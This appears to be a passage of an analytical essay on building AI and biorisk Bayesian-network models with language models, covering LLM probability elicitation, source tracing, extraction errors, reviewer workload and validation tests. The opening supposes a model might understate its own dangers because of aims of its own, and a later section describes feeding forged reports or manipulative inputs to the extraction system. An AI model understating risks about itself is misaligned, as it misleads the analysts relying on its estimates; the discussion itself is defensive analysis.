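Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular. A model might understate its own dangers, either because of how its developer trained it or because it has aims of its own. Language models are also trained on the literature on AI risk. If an analyst extracts Carlsmith's probabilities from his report and then asks a language model to fill the gaps, the model's answers may repeat Carlsmith's views, and the network will count his opinion twice. Models also have little information about AI systems newer than their training data, which for GPT-5.1 ended in September 2024.

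The objection applies more strongly to some nodes than others. A language model is judging itself when it estimates how often AI agents would exceed their instructions, but not when it estimates how often companies pay ransoms. So far, the estimates don't show a consistent bias in AI's favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated less harm from AI than SaferAI's experts did, but Opus 4.1 estimated more on some of the same questions. This is weak reassurance, since all of these questions were about criminals misusing AI, not AI systems acting on their own.

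One response is to put people and language models on the same panel. Jackson and colleagues consider subject experts the most valid source of estimates, though a scarce one. A modeller could have language models answer every question and ask people only the questions about AI behaviour and those that most affect the result. People should answer before they see the models' estimates, to avoid anchoring on them.

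Another option is to use models from several companies. Having a single model play more specialists adds little variety to the estimates. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels, different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, the gap between specialists played by the same model had shrunk to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4.

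Suppose each estimate is typically off by 10 points. Averaging five independent estimates would reduce the error to 4.5. If all five come from one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error only falls to 9.6. Averaging one person's estimate with one model's would reduce it to 8.1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Kitson and Constantinou also found that variety helped, as the average F1 of their combined graphs fell from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.71 when they used one company's model instead of three. But models from different companies learn from many of the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

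The third reply, outside calibration, is the only one that compares the estimates with facts. An analyst can test a language model as Cooke tests human experts, by asking it questions whose answers became known after its training ended. If its 90% ranges contained the truth in only 12 of 20 cases, Cooke's method would give it almost no weight. The analyst could instead widen all its ranges until about 90% of them contain the truth. This test suits language models better than people because they can answer thousands of questions without tiring.

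Language models, like human experts, may be well calibrated on familiar questions but not on unprecedented ones. The analyst must also repeat the calibration test for every new model, because switching models changes the estimates more than switching specialists does.

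## The argument for automated extraction, premise by premise

Language models can draw causal graphs from reports, sort incidents and estimate probabilities, but they make mistakes at each of these tasks. The argument for combining the tasks in a system that builds risk models automatically has five premises:

1. Formal models improve decisions about strategic and catastrophic risks.
2. Labour, more than missing knowledge, limits how many models people build.
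3. Existing documents contain much of what the models need.
4. Software can extract it accurately enough.
5. People can find and fix the errors at an acceptable cost.

Meyer defends all five premises. Marx's prototype is based on the assumptions that labour is the obstacle and that reports contain usable causal chains. Pilditch argues only for formal models, and he built his own by hand.

### Do formal models improve decisions?

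Touzet and colleagues call rigorous risk modelling the cornerstone of managing AI risk. Pilditch argues in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* that the events in a long-range forecast depend on one another whether or not anybody writes this down. People who reason informally face the same complexity, but nobody can check how they dealt with it.

Tidier reasoning may still not lead to better decisions. In *Discussion*, Meyer writes that early results suggest formal models outperform intuition on complex risks, but in the same chapter he leaves empirical validation to future work. The National Research Council advised against relying on the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which was also a formal model.

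Some decisions may not need a model. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts on AI and biology were unsure how the risk would develop, but many thought people could reduce it meaningfully today. They favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards on AI models, screening of synthesis orders, monitoring, and preparation for an outbreak.

Someone still has to divide a budget among those layers, and even a tiny model helps. Suppose an outbreak has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. Preparation would cut the cost of an outbreak by 30%, saving an expected $30 million a year. Screening, at the same price, is the better purchase if it would prevent more than 30% of outbreaks, so an expert only has to judge whether it would. Meyer similarly writes that it is often enough to know whether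 a probability is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

This supports small models that isolate a decisive number. It supports a large network less well if the network's main output is a total probability of catastrophe, because nobody can compare that probability with a record of outcomes.

### Is labour the obstacle?

In the *Introduction* to his thesis, Meyer writes that building a single model by hand takes dozens of expert-hours. He and Coleman Snell estimate in their *Research Proposal* for AMTAIR that modelling by hand takes five to ten times as many person-hours for similar coverage. Marx calls risk modelling "time intensive". In finance, advocates of Bayesian networks have suggested that generative AI might solve a problem that held causal modelling back, according to *Iran confusion makes the case for causal modelling*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

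How much time automated extraction saves depends on which part of the work is slow. SaferAI spent its eight weeks on one ransomware scenario collecting experts' estimates rather than reading. Suppose a network takes 200 hours to build, with 50 spent reading and drawing the graph and 150 spent obtaining the probabilities from experts. Software that did the reading and drawing instantly would save a quarter of the time. To make the whole job five times faster, it would have to cut the total to 40 hours by also replacing most of the experts' estimates with its own.

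Experts often don't know the numbers, which makes that trade harder to justify than if they were merely busy. Pilditch's table for whether people want to build an AGI has 16 entries. Nine repeat the same 80% figure, which he took from Carlsmith, and he calls the other seven speculative. A program that read Carlsmith's report faster than Pilditch did would not have found those seven. The Federation of American Scientists likewise reports that limited data make it hard to set credible baselines for AI's effect on biological risk. Avin (2024), in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, adds that researchers' predictions about AI tend to fare poorly because of biases, partial perspectives, non-linear trends and hidden feedback. If so, faster reading will produce more models without making them better informed.

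Marx's answer is that automated modelling is mainly valuable for finding the few variables, among hundreds, where more work by people would help most. Fifty rough networks could show that the same unknown number matters in 40 of them, and somebody could then study it.

A program that ranks variables by the value of information depends on the uncertainty stated for each one. Suppose a language model estimates a probability at 1% to 2% when the evidence allows anything from 1% to 30%. The narrow range makes further study look worthless, so experts who follow the ranking would neglect the number they most need to study. This is a realistic worry, since the ranges in Lorenz and Fritz's tests often missed the true score. Widening every range before calculating the ranking would reduce the problem.

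Labour therefore seems to be the main limit on how many causal graphs people draw, and missing knowledge the main limit on the probabilities that go into them. Automation directly reduces the labour, but it can help with the missing knowledge only by showing where to look.

### What the documents contain

Carlsmith spent months on his model, and in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* Meyer suggests that other texts contain similarly rigorous reasoning that nobody has yet made explicit. One difficulty is that a text can lack information the model needs, as the invented paragraph about competition and safety tests did for seven of the 11 probabilities. A larger collection of documents should fill some of these gaps, but it creates a risk of counting the same evidence more than once.

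The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a report would warn of a certain hazard with probability 60% if the hazard is real and 20% if it isn't. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence

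A prior probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If each warning triples the odds, five independent warnings multiply them by 3⁵, or 243, giving odds of 243 to 99, a probability of 71%. If four of the warnings repeat the fifth, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

| Independent origins behind the five reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the hazard is real |
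| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 27 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 | 71% |

Pilditch illustrates the point with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who heard the same news twice and asked for the names of its sources. Lincoln explained that reports from people working without knowledge of each other would have made the news more credible, but the same story arriving by two routes would not.

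Usually an analyst isn't sure whether the reports are independent. A 50% chance that four of the five are copies gives a probability of 3.3%, well below 37%, the midpoint between 2.9% for copied reports and 71% for independent ones. Five matching warnings are much more likely if four authors copied than if all five reached the same conclusion separately, so the agreement is itself evidence of copying. Even a 1% chance of copying lowers the 71% to 27%. A system that reads thousands of documents would therefore need strong evidence of independence before it treated their agreement as confirmation.

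The remedy is source tracing, in which the analyst follows each claim back through its citations to a measurement, a record or somebody's own judgement, then groups the claims by origin. In the network, each origin gets one node with arrows to all the reports that repeat it, so once the state of the origin is known, those reports add no further information.

Software can follow citations quickly, but authors also borrow without citing. Unusual figures or mistakes that appear in more than one report suggest borrowing. Some reports are only partly independent, such as a new analysis of old data, which can correct errors in the first analysis but not in the data. An analyst who can't settle such a case can run the network twice, treating the reports first as one origin and then as two, and see whether the decision changes.

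Tracing doesn't help when evidence was never published. Suppose ten independent teams looked for the hazard, and only the five that found it wrote reports. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, or one-half. With all ten results, the odds are 243 × (½)⁵ to 99, and the probability is 7%. An analyst who sees only the five published reports will arrive at 71%, even though those reports are independent. People who think a risk is negligible seldom write long reports about it, so a collection of documents on AI catastrophe will probably lean towards alarm. A collection of company announcements will probably lean towards reassurance.

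Marx's demonstration shows how much a single document's purpose can shape a network. He used *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, in which a bipartisan US commission calls for immediate action on biological threats. Of the ten sources of harm that his software ranked highest, nine are weaknesses in preparation or supply, such as the lack of a national public health data system or of a single White House official in charge of biodefence. The tenth, natural mutation of a pathogen, is the only one that is itself a hazard. These weaknesses may well be the most important ones, but a commission that wants reforms will describe the harm that follows from not having them, and a program that extracts its causal chains will then rank the lack of those reforms as a leading source of harm.

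Someone could also write documents to influence the network. A company that expected a regulator to use such a system could publish a dozen reports under different names, all blaming its customers for accidents. Meyer advises caution with adversarial or politically contentious texts. He says a proper test should include attacks such as misleading causal claims and inputs that manipulate the language model directly. He also suspects that language models give too much weight to what comes early in a document and to authors who claim expertise, which a forger could exploit.

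Source tracing limits this kind of attack if it reveals the common author, because a dozen reports from one company then count as one at most. If the authorship stays hidden, the analyst can remove each group of similar documents in turn and recalculate. If removing one group makes a conclusion disappear, the analyst should look more closely at who wrote those documents.

### How accurate extraction has to be

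Meyer and Snell report that Claude 3.7 found the variables and causal links in Carlsmith's work as accurately as people did. Carlsmith's report is an unusually easy case, though, because he numbered his premises and gave each a probability. In the same proposal, Meyer and Snell rate the risk that extraction will not be good enough as medium to high.

Small error rates add up. If a network has 20 arrows and each is right 90% of the time, independently, the chance that all 20 are right is

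0.9²⁰ = 0.12

or 12%. At 80% accuracy per arrow, it is about 1%. For an even chance of a perfect graph, each arrow would have to be right 96.6% of the time.

In practice, errors tend to come in groups, because a program that misunderstands a paragraph will get several arrows wrong at once. If the program took ten arrows from each of two paragraphs, and got all ten right 90% of the time and all ten wrong otherwise, the chance of a perfect graph would be 81%. The average number of wrong arrows would still be two, but any given graph would have either none, 10 or 20.

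Meyer replies that people rarely map complex arguments at all, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect graph is no graph. That is often true, but no graph may be better than one that leads to the wrong decision. Whether a wrong arrow changes the decision depends on where it is in the graph and how closely balanced the options are.

The earlier example of a regulator's audit shows this. The audit affects rushed releases, safeguards and staff complacency, and the three effects together reduce the expected loss by $112,700. The table shows what happens, at three possible prices for the audit, if the software misses one of the three arrows from it.

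| Arrow that the software misses | Calculated value of the audit | Buy at $5,000? | Buy at $50,000? | Buy at $150,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $112,700 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit to rushed releases | $12,400 | Yes | No (wrong) | No |
| Audit to safeguards | −$52,500 | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No |
| Audit to complacency | $206,700 | Yes | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

At $150,000, only a missing complacency arrow can cause a mistake. So if the software finds each arrow 90% of the time and the rest of the network is correct, the regulator has at least a 90% chance of deciding correctly. The same is true at $5,000, where only the arrow to the safeguards matters. At $50,000, both arrows matter, and the chance is at least 81%. These figures are much higher than 12% because most mistakes in a 20-arrow graph, such as a false arrow from incidents to press coverage, would not affect this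 decision.

An analyst can use this by deleting each arrow in turn, recalculating, and listing the arrows whose deletion reverses the decision. Only those need a careful check against the source. This method misses any arrow the software never found, and such omissions may be common in subtle texts. Meyer gives the example of a passage arguing that current methods might make AI systems safe, but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. The software might extract one claim about methods and another about incentives, but lose the connection between them, which was the author's point.

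### Can people fix the errors?

AMTAIR keeps every intermediate result in readable text, and Meyer relies on human review of the extracted graph to make up for the software's mistakes.

If each arrow is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong ones without making any right ones wrong, accuracy rises to 98% per arrow. The chance that all 20 arrows are right rises from 12% to 67%. If the reviewer corrects only half of the wrong ones, that chance is 36%.

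Reviewers may do worse than they expect because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question. Researchers at the Australian National University, in a submission to the United Nations about decisions to use force, warn that this tendency can also make people less likely to use and maintain their own expertise. A neat diagram with a probability on every node could well discourage a reviewer with 200 arrows to check from using theirs. An organisation that stops building networks by hand may eventually have nobody who can judge whether a network is good.

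Analysts can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some, as SaferAI did when it falsified three baseline probabilities. Suppose an analyst adds ten false arrows to a graph, and the reviewer catches seven of them along with 14 real mistakes. A 70% detection rate implies about 20 real mistakes in total, so about six remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.

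The other half of the premise concerns how much time automation saves. Suppose a reviewer needs two hours to read a paper like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's, which is the only way to notice missing arrows, and three minutes to check each of 20 extracted arrows. The review then takes three hours, compared with the roughly five that Meyer's two readers each needed to do everything by hand. That saving is useful but well short of the five- to tenfold gain that Meyer and Snell expect. A tenfold gain would leave the reviewer half an hour, enough to check ten of the 20 arrows without reading the paper.

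Reviewing the 1,500 variable-merging decisions in Marx's demonstration would take a person another 25 hours, at one minute each. The reviewer also has to know the subject. Marx couldn't judge his own chains about biological risk, and the people who could are the scarce experts whose time the software was supposed to save.

Checking takes less work if reviewers look only at the arrows that could reverse a decision. The premise is therefore most plausible for a specific decision and a small number of arrows, and least plausible for a large general-purpose network that different people will use to answer questions nobody has thought of yet.

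### Tests that could settle the matter

Researchers have tested whether software can recover the structure and the probabilities of networks that experts have already published. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a method called PromptBN had a language model propose the arrows without any data. The score is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the published graph. PromptBN scored 0 on Asia and 0.6 on Cancer, which are both small networks, and 35.6 on Insurance. Insurance has 52 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would score 52. The 35.6 was still the best result among the methods that used only a language model.

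Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested conditional probabilities from language models on 80 published networks covering subjects from healthcare to finance. Asking the models for the probabilities gave better results than using random or uniform tables or reading the probabilities off the models' next-word predictions. A uniform table gives every yes-or-no event a 50% chance, so beating it is a low standard for rare events. Nafar and colleagues suggest using the answers as a starting point for estimates from data, especially when data are scarce.

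These experiments test the knowledge language models acquired in training, not their ability to extract a network from documents. A model may also have memorised a well-known network such as Asia. A closer test of extraction would use an unpublished network built by experts and give the software only the documents those experts had read.

Another test is a blind comparison with networks that people have built by hand. Several people and the software would each turn the same report into a network, and the report's author would judge the networks without knowing who or what had made each one. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) compares a language model's network with ones made by statistical algorithms, not people, in a case study of sleep, health and lifestyle. Meyer's comparison with two human readers is closer to this test, but it is small.

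The software's network should be compared with several human versions, because people can reasonably build different networks from the same document. *Appendix N* of Meyer's thesis describes some of the choices his readers made. They kept relations between states as one variable because dividing it further seemed to lose coherence. They also had to decide whether present effects and future possibilities needed separate variables, and how much unstated background to include. The software passes if its network differs from the human ones no more than they differ from one another, and if its mistakes are no more likely than human mistakes to reverse a decision. Meyer and Snell plan a similar test, in which several experts annotate each document independently and their level of agreement is the baseline.

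Predicting later events is a harder test. The analyst gives the software only documents from before a certain date, then compares the network's probabilities with what happened afterwards. The language model's training data must also end by that date, or it may include the outcomes. The test therefore measures an older and probably weaker model than the one people would use today. The events also have to be common enough to count, such as ransomware payments or agents exceeding their instructions, so even a good result would be weak evidence that the network's probabilities for catastrophes are accurate.

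A prediction test should include a baseline that uses the same documents but no network. If the language model forecasts just as well when asked directly for a probability, the network has not improved the forecasts. The network might still be useful for its explanations, or for calculating the effects of policies.

In the remaining test, the analyst extracts several networks, uses each to rank the same policies, and compares the rankings. Meyer argues that differences between two systems matter little if they lead to similar conclusions about policy. Three policies can be ranked in six orders, so if five networks ranked them at random, the chance that all five would agree is (1/6)⁴, or about one in 1,300. Agreement is therefore impressive if the networks come from separate evidence, but if they come from the same documents or the same language model, it may only reflect a shared mistake.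 Including some hand-built networks would help to show whether it does.

A disagreement between rankings isn't always serious. If two policies reduce the risk by 2.0 and 2.1 points, choosing the worse one leaves the risk only 0.1 points higher. The test should therefore measure how much risk reduction a decision-maker would lose by following one network if another were correct.

Whoever runs these tests should decide in advance what counts as failure. Meyer and Snell would consider stopping after four, six and eight months. One reason to stop would be that automation "proves fundamentally limited", but they give no numerical threshold for this, so two people could disagree about whether 75% accuracy meant the project had failed.

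### Comparing the alternatives

Even if automated extraction works, another method may give better results for the same effort. The simplest alternative is a small network built by hand. Pilditch's has 11 variables, and Marx describes a report by Luca Righetti that models a single bioterrorism scenario using carefully elicited expert probabilities. A person can examine every arrow in a network this small and explain it to a minister. However, a model of one scenario leaves out all the others, and somebody has to rebuild the network when the technology changes.

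In conditional forecasting, the analyst asks people for the probability of an outcome under stated conditions, without using a network. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If these annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate.

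The forecasters answered an important question directly, without a causal graph. But a conditional forecast doesn't show why the risk rises. Laboratory equipment may also be cheaper in the years when language models match virologists, so keeping the models below that level might not bring the risk back to 0.3%. Forecasters also have to answer a new question for each combination of conditions, whereas a network can calculate the answers from fewer inputs if its structure is right. The two methods work well together because an analyst can compare a network's result with a direct forecast and investigate any large gap.

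The last alternative keeps the extraction software but limits it to drafting and updating networks that people control. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a US policy group, proposes something similar for warnings of international conflict. Its models would give an analyst data points to compare rather than finished intelligence. Meyer likewise calls extracted structures excellent starting points for refinement.

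Drafts can cause anchoring, because a person who starts from the software's graph may never think of the variables it left out. Sketching the main variables before looking at the draft would reduce this risk. Updating an existing network is safer, because people have already decided what belongs in it and the software only has to find what has changed.

Suppose 100 new reports a month contain 2,000 causal claims, and the software reads 90% of them correctly. If 5% of the correctly read claims are new to the network, that makes 90 real additions. If all 200 misread claims also look new, a person has 290 passages to check. At three minutes each, that takes 14.5 hours a month, far less than reading 100 reports would take. Fewer than a third of the flagged passages would contain anything new, but the person checking would spend three minutes on each false alarm and keep it out of the network.
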